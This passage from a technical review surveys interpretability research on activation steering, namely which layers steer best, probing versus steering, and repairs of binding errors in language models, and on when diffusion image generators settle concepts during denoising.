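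For personality traits, the best depth seems to depend more on the model than on the trait. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) instructed three models to be evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination, and measured how much each layer changed the activations in response, excluding changes inherited from earlier layers. Within each model, the pattern across layers was nearly the same for all three traits. In eight of the nine combinations of model and trait, the steering layer was the last one with a large change of its own, or the layer after it. An earlier study had chosen the steering layers for two of the models, and Heyman and Vandeputte chose those for the third. Hundia and colleagues, however, report that the best layer often differs between behaviours as well as between models.

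Writing style has no clear single best layer either. *DimSteer* (2026) reports a small sweep of six layers in Qwen3.5-4B, with four prompts and three style directions per prompt. Layers 18–24 gave the most consistent balance between a visible change in style and fluent text. The best layer can also differ between targets of the same kind. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) reports that the best layer and strength for steering factual answers changed with the target language.

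The next table puts the main results together, along with Raj's sweep of seven behaviours.

| Target | Study | Model | Steer-best depth | Measure of success | Size of edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token facts | Billa | Gemma-2-2B | About 0.9 | Probability of the target word | Difference-of-means vector, not matched to the other studies |
| Truthfulness | Sadeghi and Becker | Llama-3.1-8B; Qwen3.5-9B; Gemma-3-12B | 0.32; 0.45; 0.45 | Gap between true and false answers | 10% of activation length (1% in Gemma) |
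| Sentiment | Sadeghi and Becker | Llama-3.1-8B; Qwen3.5-9B; Gemma-3-12B | 0.52–0.90; 0.90; 0.51 | Odds of positive over negative words | 10% of activation length (1% in Gemma) |
| Seven behaviours | Raj | Four chat models | 0.35–0.70 | Change in behaviour on test questions | Tuned, but not scaled to activation length |
| Writing style | *DimSteer* | Qwen3.5-4B | Layers 18–24 | Judge model's view of style and fluency | Same strengths at every layer |
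| Short replies | Kang and colleagues | Two Llama and two Qwen models | Middle | Shortening and relevance | Length 1, times one of five strengths |
| Language of reply | Kang and colleagues | Two Llama and two Qwen models | Earlier | Correct language and relevance | Length 1, times one of five strengths |
| Language features | Wang and Koehn | Gemma-3-12B | 0.13 and 1.00 | Accuracy on A-or-B questions | Tuned at each layer |

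The kind of target leaves much of the conflict between layer sweeps unexplained. The best depth for sentiment ranges from 0.51 to 0.90, depending on the model. Next-token facts and truthfulness both concern correct information, yet steering works best near the output for next-token facts and in the first half of the network for truthfulness. The measure of success also changes from target to target, so a difference between two rows may be unrelated to where the concepts form.

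### Training

The best layer can change even when the target stays the same, as it does between two small diffusion language models, MDLM and SEDD. Both have the same 12-layer architecture and were trained on the same text, but with different losses (the quantities that training minimises). MDLM learned to fill in masked tokens, while SEDD learned to estimate how probable one token is relative to another. *Steering Without Breaking* steered the sentiment of both models' text, three layers at a time, and measured the swing, the difference in the share of positive texts between steering one way and steering the other.

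In MDLM, the swing was 74.2 percentage points at layers 5–7 and shrank steadily to 59.8 points at layers 9–11. In SEDD, it was 38.8 points at layers 5–7 and 90.8 points at layers 8–10. The swing was largest at a normalised depth of 0.45–0.64 in MDLM and 0.73–0.91 in SEDD.

The comparison with probes is less clear. In MDLM, a sentiment probe was most accurate at layer 8, just after the best layers for steering, but its accuracy stayed between 82.7% and 84.7% from layer 5 to layer 11. In SEDD, probes also did best in late layers. Features that separate sentiment more strongly don't necessarily steer it more strongly. At layer 7, SEDD's autoencoder features separated positive from negative text 2.1 times as strongly in total as MDLM's, but steering layers 5–7 had about half the effect in SEDD that it had in MDLM.

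One pair of models is too little evidence for the researchers' conclusion that the loss, not the architecture, determines where steering works. LLaDA, a much larger model, also learned by filling in masked tokens, but steering it worked best at layer 26 of 32, not in the middle. Steering MDLM's earlier layers may also have worked better partly because it disturbed the model more. Perplexity, which rises as text becomes less natural, was 51 when the researchers steered layers 5–7 and 43 when they steered layers 9–11. Still, the reversal between MDLM and SEDD is large, and neither the target nor the measure of success can explain it.

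### How researchers measure success

The peak at the last layer of Gemma-3-12B may come from correcting a bias towards one answer, as TopoSteer's gains in late layers may have. Wang and Koehn asked the model to answer "A" or "B" and compared the scores of the two letters. They added a fixed vector v for each language at the last token of the prompt. After the last layer, only the final rescaling and the unembedding matrix remain, so

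score(A) − score(B) = c(u·h + αu·v).

Here h is the activation, u is the difference between the output weights for the two letters (including the fixed weights of the rescaling), and c is a positive number. The term αu·v is the same for every question in a language, so steering can raise accuracy only if the model was choosing one letter too often.

Suppose u·h is 3 and 2 for two questions whose answer is A, and 1 and 0.5 for two whose answer is B. The model answers A every time, so it gets two of the four right. If steering subtracts 1.5 from each value, all four answers become correct, even though u·h separates the A questions from the B questions no better than before.

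A bias of this kind would fit Gemma's accuracy without steering, which was 54.5% where guessing gives 50%. One of Wang and Koehn's controls also agrees with the formula. When they added a multiple of h itself, which makes u·h larger but can't change its sign, accuracy changed little.

At layer 6, the vector passes through 41 more layers and could either have a more complex effect or correct the same bias. Asking each question twice, with the options swapped, would help to distinguish these possibilities. The half-point gap between the two peaks means little because it amounts to four or five of the 900 validation questions, which Wang and Koehn also used to tune the strength. On new questions, the gain at layer 47 was 11.3 points.

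A late edit that makes the same words more likely on every prompt is enough when those words always count as success, as positive words did in the sentiment test and "Paris" did in Billa's. It is much less useful when the right words change with the question, as they did in the truthfulness test. This could explain why late edits in Llama and Qwen still steered sentiment but not truthfulness, even if both concepts form at the same depth.

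The studies that judged whole texts fit this account. Intervening at the last layers worked badly when Kang and colleagues scored both language and relevance, and when a classifier judged the emotion of the omni-modal models' text. The wedding vector fits less well, because an early layer worked best even though wedding words counted as success on every prompt.

### Why the probe's peak is a weak guide

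Comparisons between probing and steering also depend on measurement. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis, 2026) studied speech recognition models, which make more errors for some groups of speakers than for others. The researchers steered the models by adding vectors that moved one group's activations towards those of a group with fewer errors. They then compared each layer's probe accuracy with the largest reduction in errors from steering at that layer.

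For the speaker's sex in the Whisper model, the rank correlation between probing and steering performance across layers was 0.004. Probes did best at layer 9 and steering at layer 23. For age in the HuBERT model, the correlation was 0.64, with probes doing best at layer 13 and steering at layer 12.

The first result is weak evidence that probing and steering are unrelated, because there was so little improvement to measure. Whisper's error rates for men and women differed by only 0.76 percentage points, and steering cut errors by about 0.2 points in the cases Bourrel and colleagues re-tested. With effects this small, chance could largely determine which layer comes out best, and random variation pulls a correlation towards zero. HuBERT had more room to improve, with a gap of 9.9 points between teenagers and people in their forties, but none of the 22 settings they re-tested reduced errors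 by as much as 0.7 points.

The same steering can even succeed on one measure and fail on another. In a third model, Wav2Vec2, steering raised the share of male speakers whom the next layer's probe classified as female from 8.09% to 99.87%, but the error rate rose slightly, from 36.76% to 36.88%.

Sadeghi and Becker's sweep points to a more basic problem with comparing peaks. Each probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random example of the concept above a random counterexample. From three-eighths of the way through each model onwards, the scores for any one concept varied by at most 0.04. In Llama, the truthfulness probe scored between 0.937 and 0.960 from layer 12 to layer 28, while the steering effect fell from 0.427 to 0.011. When the probing curve is this flat, small differences in the data can move its peak by several layers. The omni-modal study's criterion, a gap of five layers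 between the probing and steering peaks, would then mean little.

Even at a single layer, the best direction for a probe may be a poor direction for steering. Sadeghi and Becker tested this with a family of directions,

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀),

rescaled to length 1. The vectors μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations with and without the concept, I is the identity matrix, and Σ describes how much examples of the same group vary. When λ is small, the direction avoids dimensions in which the examples vary a lot. When λ is large, it approaches the difference of means.

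In an example with two dimensions that vary independently, the groups differ by 2 in the first, where the variance is 4, and by 1 in the second, where the variance is 0.25. With λ = 0, the direction before rescaling is (2/4, 1/0.25) = (0.5, 4), which points almost entirely along the second dimension even though the groups differ more in the first. With λ = 100, it is about (0.019, 0.010), close to the original two-to-one ratio of the group differences.

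Probes worked best when λ was close to the average variance within the groups. Steering worked best when λ was 10 to 316 times as large, which brings the direction much closer to the difference of means. For truthfulness, the best probe's direction moved the model's answers 21–64% as far as the difference of means did for the same side effects. For sentiment, the two worked about equally well. Across the whole sweep, steering worked better with directions nearer the difference of means in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, by a criterion that Sadeghi and Becker set in advance.

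### Which explanation the data favour

The choice of success measure best explains why some sweeps favour the last layers and others the middle. It accounts for the late peak in Gemma, and probably for the contrast between truthfulness and sentiment. Differences between models are the next best explanation, since sentiment steers best at different depths in MDLM and SEDD under the same measure. The kind of target also has some effect, most clearly in Kang and colleagues' comparison of language and length, but it can't explain most of the conflict. This ranking is tentative because none of these studies changed the measure while keeping the target, model and edit the same.

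An experiment to settle the question would steer the same models towards several kinds of target, such as a fact, a trait, a style and a language, and test every layer. Existing studies each lack part of this. Kang and colleagues tested only four layers per model. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) covers language features, personality and reasoning patterns, but steers every target at one fixed layer per model.

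The experiment should measure each target with two tests, one that counts the same words as success on every prompt and one that requires different words each time or judges the whole text. The models should include pairs that differ only in their training, with several training runs of each, so that a chance difference between runs isn't mistaken for an effect of the loss.

The edits should be the same fraction of the activation's length at every layer, with random vectors of the same size as a control. Edits of equal size can still have different side effects. Sadeghi and Becker measured side effects by how much steering changed the model's next-word probabilities on unrelated sentences. In Llama, a truthfulness vector 10% as long as the activation had a side effect about 15 times as large at layer 28 as at layer 4. Researchers should therefore run a second comparison, adjusting the strength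 until the side effects are equal at every layer. They should also choose the best layer on one set of prompts and report its effect on another.

The three explanations predict different results. If the kind of target matters most, each target will keep roughly the same best depth across models and measures. If training matters most, the best depths for all targets will shift together between models. If measurement matters most, the best layer for a given target and model will move towards the output when the same words count as success on every prompt.

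## Whether a wrong answer means the binding is missing or unused

Layer sweeps look for the best place to push a model towards a target. To correct a binding error, one also has to know where the error arose. Suppose a model reads "Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam" and then answers that Ann loves jam. There are two possibilities:

- The binding is missing. The activations don't link Ann to pie, so someone has to supply the link before the model reads it, by restating it in the prompt or editing the tokens in the list.
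- The binding is unused. The activations do link Ann to pie, but "jam" still gets the highest score. A repair can then come later, at the last token, where the model forms its answer.

A binding can also be missing at one position and present at another. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) found that a language model rereads a binding from its source when a question requires it, rather than keeping it in a persistent slot. If a probe detects no binding at the last token, the right pair may still be present in the list, and the model may have failed to retrieve it.

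### Reading the right answer when the model gets it wrong

Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, measured how often a probe could find the right answer when the model gave a wrong one. Each prompt paired eight nouns with eight action words, followed by 64 random tokens and a question of the form "The task for X is:". The pairs changed every time, so a model couldn't answer from anything it had learned in training. A linear probe at the last token chose among 25 action words. The researchers selected the probe's layer using one set of prompts and tested the probe on another.

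The study tested 16 models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters, two of which made too few errors to analyse. In the other 14, the probe found the right answer on 32% of the errors on average. That is 19.6 percentage points (95% interval 10.1 to 29.6) above the 12.5% expected from picking one of the eight listed words at random. Individual models ranged from 8% to 65%. Some errors therefore involve bindings that the model has but doesn't use, but in the average model the probe failed on about two-thirds of the errors.

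In a control, the researchers kept the list the same and asked about each of the eight nouns in turn. A probe that only recognised which words were in the list, or which came last, would be right one time in eight. The probe's accuracy was 0.371 higher than that on average. This control included questions that the models answered correctly, so it shows what the probe reads in general, not on the errors specifically.

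### Steering towards the probe's answer

If the right answer is readable, it can serve as a target for steering. For each action word, Ravulapalli and colleagues averaged the last-token activations from training prompts where that word was the right answer. When the probe and the model disagreed, they steered from the model's answer towards the probe's:

h ← h + 0.5‖h‖ · (μ_probe − μ_model) / ‖μ_probe − μ_model‖.

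Here μ_probe and μ_model are the averages for the two answers, and ‖h‖ is the length of the activation. When the probe and the model gave the same answer, the edit was zero. The method required correct answers only to train the probe and choose the layer.

This experiment used six pairs and 256 filler tokens. Accuracy rose in all eight models tested, by 0.168 on average (95% interval 0.066 to 0.280). The table shows four of these models.

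| Model | Layer steered | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Errors repaired | Errors repaired with the right answer as target | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 12 of 24 | 0.323 | 0.752 | 67% | 94% | 93% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 22 of 32 | 0.487 | 0.760 | 63% | 96% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24 of 28 | 0.320 | 0.415 | 31% | 94% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 14 of 32 | 0.247 | 0.287 | 10% | 18% | 86% |

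Random vectors of the same size repaired 2% to 18% of errors across the eight models, so the direction matters. Steering towards the known right answer shows what a perfect probe could achieve at the same layer, which helps tell whether a weak repair is due to the layer or the probe. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, steering at the chosen layer works well, but the probe often predicts the wrong word. Out of 1,000 questions, steering fixes about 210 errors and makes about 115 correct answers wrong.

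In DeepSeek-Coder, even steering toward the right target at layer 14 repairs only 18% of errors, so a better probe wouldn't help much there. Layer 14 may be a bad place to steer this model. On the eight-pair task, the probe worked best at layers 29 and 30.

The choice of site matters in other models too, and a site that works in one model family may not work in another. In a second implementation that used a fixed site, the same method repaired 25–59% of errors in four Pythia models but at most 19% in four small models from other families. Even with the right answer as the target, it repaired only 13–38% of errors in the non-Pythia models.

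### Why the final layer proves little

To check their code, Ravulapalli and colleagues added the difference between the output weights of the right answer and the model's answer at the final block, which repaired 99% to 100% of the errors in every model. Like Wang and Koehn's vectors at the last layer of Gemma, this edit shifts the gap between two words' scores by an amount that doesn't depend on the activation (ignoring the final rescaling). Here the shift always favours the right answer, so a large enough edit makes the model choose it. The edit would work just as well on a model that had never seen the list, so success at the final layer is no evidence that the binding was present.

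This objection also applies, less strongly, to steering at an earlier layer, because the added vector represents an answer rather than the pairing of a noun with an answer. The evidence that the binding was present comes from the probe, while the repair shows that the chosen layer can control the output.

An edit that corrects only the lookup is better evidence. For example, when Assouel, Campbell and Webb corrected weak position IDs in Qwen2-VL, the model still had to retrieve the colour and shape itself.

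### What the output scores still contain

A model can fail to use a binding even when the information survives from the last activation to the output scores. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives an example. Suppose the right answer Z is 0 or 1, and the model gives answer 0 a score of 0 and answer 1 a score of Z − 2. The second score is always −2 or −1, so the model always answers 0 and is wrong whenever Z is 1, even though Z can be read exactly from the second score.

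They tested this in Pythia-1.4B by training one decoder on the final activation and another on the scores of the 25 candidate words. On 193 errors by the fully trained model, neither decoder was detectably better. Both did poorly (14% and 18% correct), so the test could easily have missed a difference. The right word ranked second in only 43 of these errors, so most were not near misses.

The balance between missing and unused bindings also changes during training. The table shows three checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B on six-pair tasks, where picking a listed word at random gives 17% accuracy. The probe and repair columns use different sets of prompts, and the layers vary between checkpoints.

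| Training step | Errors where the probe was right | Errors repaired, probe's answer as target | Errors repaired, right answer as target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23% | 1% | 3% |
| 8,000 | 23% | 19% | 80% |
| 143,000 | 83% | 64% | 89% |

At step 8,000, steering already worked when the target was right, but the probe rarely found the right target. By the end of training, it usually did. The simplest reading is that the binding was mostly missing from the last token early in training, and later was mostly present but the model didn't use it. The probe could also have failed at first because the binding was present but not linearly decodable.

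### Bindings the model never computes

Some bindings are missing because they depend on a change that the model has not worked out. If a sock starts in Box S and later moves to Box R, the original pair appears in the text but the new one may not. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* found that language models retrieve the relevant pieces and combine them at the last token, once the question is clear, rather than updating the pair step by step. Work by Oh and Demberg found much the same for swapped boxes.

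When a later instruction overwrote a pair, Ravulapalli and colleagues found that, on questions the model answered wrongly, a probe did little better than picking a listed word at random. On a task with boxes, Ravulapalli and Chadha could read the original contents 54–87% of the time, but the current contents at most 29% of the time. There may be no current binding to edit before the question arrives, in which case an earlier edit would have to change the original pair or the instruction that updates it.

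Both kinds of failure can occur in models trained on the same small set of scenes. In *Input Pathways Shape Few-Shot, Not Zero-Shot, Binding in Tiny Transformers*, Ootani (2026) trained transformers with 6,000 to 10,000 parameters on every possible scene with a left and a right object, each with one of four colours and one of four shapes. Training left out one type of question, such as the shape of the right-hand object, and all the models failed on it.

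When the scene was described in words, the answer was no longer readable at the position where the model had to respond. The answer stayed readable when the scene was given as a code with a separate entry for each property, but the output depended more on the wrong object's entry than on the right one. These models are far smaller than any practical language model and had learned something close to a lookup table, so the results show that both failures are possible but don't show how common they are.

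### Information that serves one question and not another

A binding that goes unused for one question may still matter for another. *Slot Machines* studied lists such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool. Carol is funny." In Qwen3-32B, the tokens of Bob's sentence hold Bob's trait in a current-entity slot and Alice's trait in a prior-entity slot. These slots use largely separate directions in the activations. A probe with one slot identified the characters' traits with 30% accuracy, and adding a second slot raised this to 47%, averaged over all positions and the characters mentioned so far.

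The researchers then found by patching that the model used only the copy of Alice's trait in her own sentence, though a probe could read the answer in Bob's sentence too. When they replaced the activations of Alice's sentence with those from a text where Alice had a different trait, the model changed its answer about whether anyone in the list was tall. Patching the copy in Bob's sentence had almost no effect. The results were the same when the model had to name the tall character.

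The model does use the prior-entity slot for some tasks, though. Patching it changed the answer to "Who came after Alice?", and steering it at the input to the MLPs made the model more likely to report that two neighbouring characters had opposite traits. A researcher who wants to change what the model recalls about Alice should therefore edit Alice's own tokens, even if a probe can decode her trait just as well from Bob's.

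Holding two complete bindings at one token is harder. In "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", both people relate to "food", which comes after both names, so both links have to form at that word or later. The test added "Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks" and made each model immediately complete a sentence such as "Alice is the one who prepares".

Qwen3-32B scored barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Larger open models, including Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-R1, also regularly made errors. Even 75% would be weak evidence of success, because a model could reach that score by recording one link per object and guessing the other. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two of the newest models in the test, succeeded most consistently.

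Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence, and they also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where each person's name can hold its own link. The difficulty seems to come from putting two links on one token. When a model fails, the links may be missing, but they may also have formed and gone unused, since this test measured only answers. If they are missing, a model that reasons in writing could supply them by restating the facts in separate sentences.

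### Failing to answer and choosing the wrong word

Some apparent binding errors aren't caused by binding. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, gave models prompts like "KEY1 = [apple]", then filler, then "KEY2 = [banana]", then more filler and a question about KEY1. They compared the scores of about 50 candidate words with those of all other tokens. This separates errors where the model's top token isn't a candidate, meaning the model failed to answer, from errors where the top token is the wrong candidate.

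With 256 tokens of filler that often repeated the competing word, Qwen2.5-3B answered 11% of questions correctly. About 65% of its errors were wrong candidates and 35% were failures to answer. Karim and colleagues conclude that most errors in hard cases are wrong candidates, but the result depends on the filler. When the filler was one token repeated 1,024 times, every error was a failure to answer.

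In another test, the prompt assigned one value to one key. After 256 repeated filler tokens, the model never answered correctly, but the right word still ranked above all the other candidates 78% of the time. The binding was probably intact in most of these cases, so it would make more sense to get the model to give an answer than to edit what it recalls.

For the wrong-candidate errors, a probe on the last layer found the right word 74% of the time at a distance of 256 tokens. At layer 18, halfway through the model, the probe found it only 8% of the time. A middle-layer repair guided by this probe would rarely have targeted the right word.

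The 2% chance level that Karim and colleagues compare with the 74%, based on 50 candidates, is too low. The prompt assigns only two values, so a probe that detected the assigned words but not which key each belonged to could be right about half the time. In a harder version, the prompt assigned three values in turn to one key, and the model had to give the first. The probe found that value on 35% of the wrong-candidate errors, about the rate expected from picking one of the three at random. Switching the question to another key, as Ravulapalli and colleagues did with their nouns, would show how much of the 74% reflects binding.

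The repair with the largest improvement is checkpointing, which restates the right pair every 128 tokens in the filler before the question. At a distance of 1,024 tokens, it raised Qwen2.5-3B's score from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400. The model can evidently do the task when the pair is nearby. But checkpointing supplies a new binding, so it should work whether the original was missing or unused. Karim and colleagues designed controls that restate an irrelevant or wrong pair, but they report results only for the right pair.

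In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct at 2,048 tokens, checkpointing raised accuracy on the three-value task only from 0% to 0.3%. The researchers say this is because the model had stopped giving answers at all. That can't fully explain the failure, because on average the right word still scored lower than the best wrong candidate.

Ravulapalli and colleagues tried a version that doesn't require knowing the answer. They read the pair with a probe and restated it just before the question, which raised accuracy by 0.205 on average across six models. Restating a pair with a wrong action word lowered accuracy, so the content of the restatement mattered, not just its format. The largest gain, 0.407 in DeepSeek-Coder, is hard to explain, because in the main experiment the probe had found the right answer on only 14% of that model's errors.

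### Comparison with human binding errors

Like illusory conjunctions, these mistakes can combine items that are really present. The repair experiment guaranteed this resemblance because Ravulapalli and colleagues scored only the six listed action words, so every error had to be a swap. For the eight-pair task, they don't report how many errors named a listed word and how many named one of the 17 others. Treisman and Schmidt used that comparison to rule out guessing.

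The right pairing often survives inside the model when the answer is wrong, and the same may be true of brains. Alleman, Panichello and colleagues (2024), in *The neural basis of swap errors in working memory*, recorded neurons in two monkeys that had to remember an upper and a lower colour. After a delay, a cue showed which colour to report. If a swap came from a wrong pairing in memory, the neurons should have represented the colours in the wrong places before the cue.

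The evidence for this was weak in both monkeys, although one showed some signs of it. After the cue, activity on swap trials clearly differed from activity on correct trials, and it mostly looked as if the monkey had selected the wrong item from a correct memory. This fits McMaster and colleagues' account, in which people remember the pairings but look up the wrong one. The question isn't settled for people, and *Alpha phase coding supports feature binding during working memory maintenance* still lists informed guessing and true binding failures among the competing explanations.

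Even some illusory conjunctions may involve a binding that exists but can't be reported. Dalrymple, Barton and Kingstone (2013) report in *A world unglued* that R.M., the patient with parietal damage who often paired colours with the wrong shapes, named the colour of a word's letters faster when the word was that colour's name. They interpret this as binding without awareness.

Treccani (2018) explains in *The Neuropsychology of Feature Binding and Conscious Perception* that, in later versions of Treisman's theory, early visual areas can bind some features without attention, and attention then selects or confirms the bindings that reach awareness. On that view, an illusory conjunction could also be a failure to use a correct binding. However, one patient's reaction times are much weaker evidence of this than a probe and a successful repair in the same model.

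## When image generators fix a concept during denoising

A steering vector may fail at a late layer of a language model because the answer is already fixed or because the vector for that layer is poor. Diffusion image generators make it easier to isolate the effect of timing, because researchers can start from the same noise, switch to the same new prompt at different timesteps, and compare the finished images.

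If a prompt change comes too late to alter the picture, the test doesn't show whether the picture had already settled or too few steps remained to change it. Edits to late layers have the same ambiguity, because fewer layers remain to act on them.

### Switching the prompt

Sammani and colleagues call their version of this test Prompt-Conditioned Intervention. They change "a person" in the prompt to "an old person" partway through denoising. Before the test, they discard any starting noise that already produces an old person from the original prompt. If too few noise patterns remain, they also steer the model away from generating old people while it uses the original prompt. They then try the switch at every timestep with 100 noise patterns and record how often a vision-language model classifies the person in the finished picture as old.

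They number the timesteps with τ, which runs from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (the finished picture), so a high τ is early. Two values summarise each curve. τ₇₀ is the latest point at which a switch still succeeds at least 70% of the time, and τ₅₀ is the latest point at which it succeeds at least half of the time. Here is an invented curve for a model that takes 50 steps:

| Switch at τ | Steps already taken | Successes out of 100 |
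|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 96 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 88 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 50 |
| 0.4 | 30 | 21 |
| 0.2 | 40 | 2 |

In this example τ₇₀ is 0.6 and τ₅₀ is 0.5, a gap of 0.1, or five steps. A smaller gap means the chance to add the concept disappears more abruptly.

The curves don't seem to depend much on the judge or the wording of the base prompt. For animals in Stable Diffusion 2.1, four vision-language models used as judges gave similar curves. Rewording the prompt changed the success rates slightly but not the shape of the curves.

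### Which concepts settle first

Sammani and colleagues tested about 800 descriptions in five models, placing each concept in eight contexts. Style, weather, season, time of day and colour had to enter the prompt earliest. Gender and age could usually wait until the middle of denoising, and accessories until somewhat later. These are the results for accessories in three of the models:

| Model | τ₇₀ | τ₅₀ |
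|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.62 | 0.53 |

A switch still worked half of the time after 59% of the denoising in Stable Diffusion XL, and after 47% in Stable Diffusion 3.5.

The success rate fell more abruptly, and often earlier, in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev than in the other three models. These two are rectified-flow models, which learn to move in a straight line from noise to a picture. One of the other three, PixArt-alpha, is a transformer, so the transformer architecture alone doesn't explain the difference. The noise schedule might explain part of it, because each model kept its own schedule and the same τ can correspond to different amounts of remaining noise.

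Context can matter as much as the type of concept. A model can add a cat to a living room later than it can add a horse. It can add a baby later to a playground than to a bus stop, but a teenager later to a bus stop than to a playground. Medical scrubs must be added to the prompt earlier for a person in a street than for a person in a hospital. Unusual combinations generally require changing the prompt earlier, perhaps because a half-formed living room has places where a cat could fit but none for a horse. An average for "animals" or "clothing" is therefore only a rough guide to when to intervene.

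Removing a concept stops working considerably earlier than adding one. Sammani and colleagues suggest that this is because the model has been building the concept into the picture from the start. The wording of the new prompt may also contribute. "A realistic photo of a person" also describes an old person, so switching to it doesn't require the person's age to change. Switching from "night" to "morning" does require a change, and the researchers note that such pairs behave differently. The point at which a concept appears fixed in this test therefore depends on the new prompt as well as on the state of the picture.

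The curves also help with editing. An early switch makes the new concept more likely to appear but changes more of the rest of the picture. Sammani and colleagues compared their method with two existing editing methods on 1,760 pictures. Switching at τ₅₀ did better than both at preserving the original picture, matching the new prompt and changing the picture in the intended direction. Earlier switches produced stronger edits, but one of the existing methods preserved more of the original.

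### Editing activations at different stages

Changing the activations may work at different timesteps than changing the prompt. In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Stable Diffusion 1.4 at the first, middle and last timesteps. They labelled each feature with the objects that appear where it is active.

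These features reveal a picture's rough layout early. During the first step, while the model's predicted picture still showed nothing recognisable, the features predicted the objects' final locations with an overlap score of about 0.26. (The score is the area shared by the predicted and actual outlines, divided by the area covered by either one.) By the middle step, the score had nearly stopped rising.

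The researchers then used the features to steer image generation. To confine an object to one quarter of the picture, they added its features to the activations there and subtracted them everywhere else. To change the style, they added a style feature, such as one for cartoons, at every location. The table shows the results. Chance is 25% for moving an object to the chosen quarter.

| Stage | τ | Object in the chosen quarter | Pictures closer to the chosen style | Average gain in style similarity | Overall change to the picture |
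|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1.0–0.6 | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.653 |
| Middle | 0.6–0.2 | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.385 |
| Final | 0.2–0 | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.114 |

Edits early in denoising could move objects. Early style edits changed the layout a great deal but did not reliably produce the intended style. Edits in the middle stage changed the style and mostly left objects where they were. When the researchers tried to move a book at this stage, a teacup in the chosen quarter of the image turned into a book, and the original book stayed in place. Edits in the final stage changed little except texture.

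The layout results partly reflect the strength of the edits. Tinaz and colleagues used a strength of 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle and 1,000 at the end, so the fall from 80% to 35% could come from weaker edits as well as worse timing. Strength can't explain the further fall to 23%, because the final edits were stronger than the middle ones. The middle edits also visibly distorted the pictures, so they were strong enough to have some effect.

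The style percentages are also easy to overrate because they count any increase in similarity to the target style, however small. Even random changes might succeed about half the time. The average gain is more informative, and it was about three times as large in the middle stage as in the other two. But the comparison favoured the middle stage, because the researchers chose the style features by inspecting pictures at the middle step. For the other stages, they used the features whose labels were closest in meaning.

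These results seem to conflict with the prompt-switching results, in which style had to enter the prompt early. Adding a style feature at every location may act more directly than changing the prompt, and so still work after the prompt has lost its influence. The criteria for success also differ. A prompt switch succeeded only if the judge recognised the style, whereas a feature edit succeeded if the picture moved slightly towards it. Testing both interventions in one model with the same judge would show how much of the difference comes from the interventions themselves.

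### Binding colours to objects

The red zebra and blue giraffe that DALL·E 2 drew for Roelfsema show that image generators make binding errors, but they don't show when the errors arise during denoising. The prompt-switching study doesn't answer this either. Its colour test involved a single table, so no second object could take the colour. When Sammani and colleagues added two concepts at once, such as a coat and snowy weather, they checked for each one separately.

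A direct test would start with the prompt "a red cube and a blue sphere" and switch to "a blue cube and a red sphere" at different timesteps. Both prompts contain the same features, so the test would measure only when the pairing settles. The researcher could also count the images in which both objects came out the same colour, since these would suggest that the model had fixed one object's colour before the other's. None of the studies discussed here ran this test.

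Most work on the problem has tried to prevent binding errors. Two methods from 2023 adjust attention while the model generates the picture. Attend-and-Excite strengthens attention to object words that the model might otherwise neglect. SynGen uses the prompt's grammar to align the attention of each adjective with that of its noun.

Binding can also fail when an edit removes an object. In *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery*, Dai, Zou and colleagues (2026) give the example of erasing the car from "a blue car next to a dog", which can produce a blue dog. Subtracting "car" from the prompt's representation can leave "blue" without a noun. Their method adjusts that representation to keep the remaining attribute-object pairs together, but only during the first 60% of the denoising steps because, they argue, layout and binding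 are still forming then.

*CoBind* (Chen, Caldwell and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more detailed timetable, with layout in the first 30% of denoising and attributes from 30% to 70%. This can't count as evidence yet, because the paper describes its layout and binding curves as "expected observations" and says the exact improvements will follow once the experiments are complete.

### Misbinding at noisy timesteps

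The closest thing to a measurement of binding over time comes from using an image generator as a classifier. The classifier adds noise ε to an existing picture up to timestep t, and the model predicts that noise under each candidate prompt. The classifier then picks the prompt with the smallest error,

error(prompt) = average of ‖ε − ε̂(noisy picture, t, prompt)‖²,

where ε̂ is the model's prediction and the average is over several timesteps and samples of noise. A prompt that describes the picture well should help the model to separate the picture from the noise.

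Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, tested Stable Diffusion 2 on pictures of two fruits or vegetables, such as a carrot and an aubergine, using prompts of the form "an orange carrot and another object" or "a purple carrot and another object". The researchers used only timesteps 800–999 of 1,000, the noisiest fifth, because earlier work had found that these gave the best accuracy on attributes.

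| Pictures | Right colour | Other object's colour |
|---|---|---|
| Natural colours | 21% | 64% |
| Unnatural colours | 62% | 34% |

The model did far worse with natural colours, which seems surprising if familiar combinations are easier to bind. The prompts may explain this, because "carrot" already implies orange. "A purple carrot and another object" therefore mentions or implies both colours in the picture, while "an orange carrot and another object" leaves out purple. The model may therefore be matching the prompt to the picture as a whole, without checking which object is purple. OpenCLIP, a model that matches images to captions, chose the other object's colour even more often, for 87% of the pictures with natural colours.

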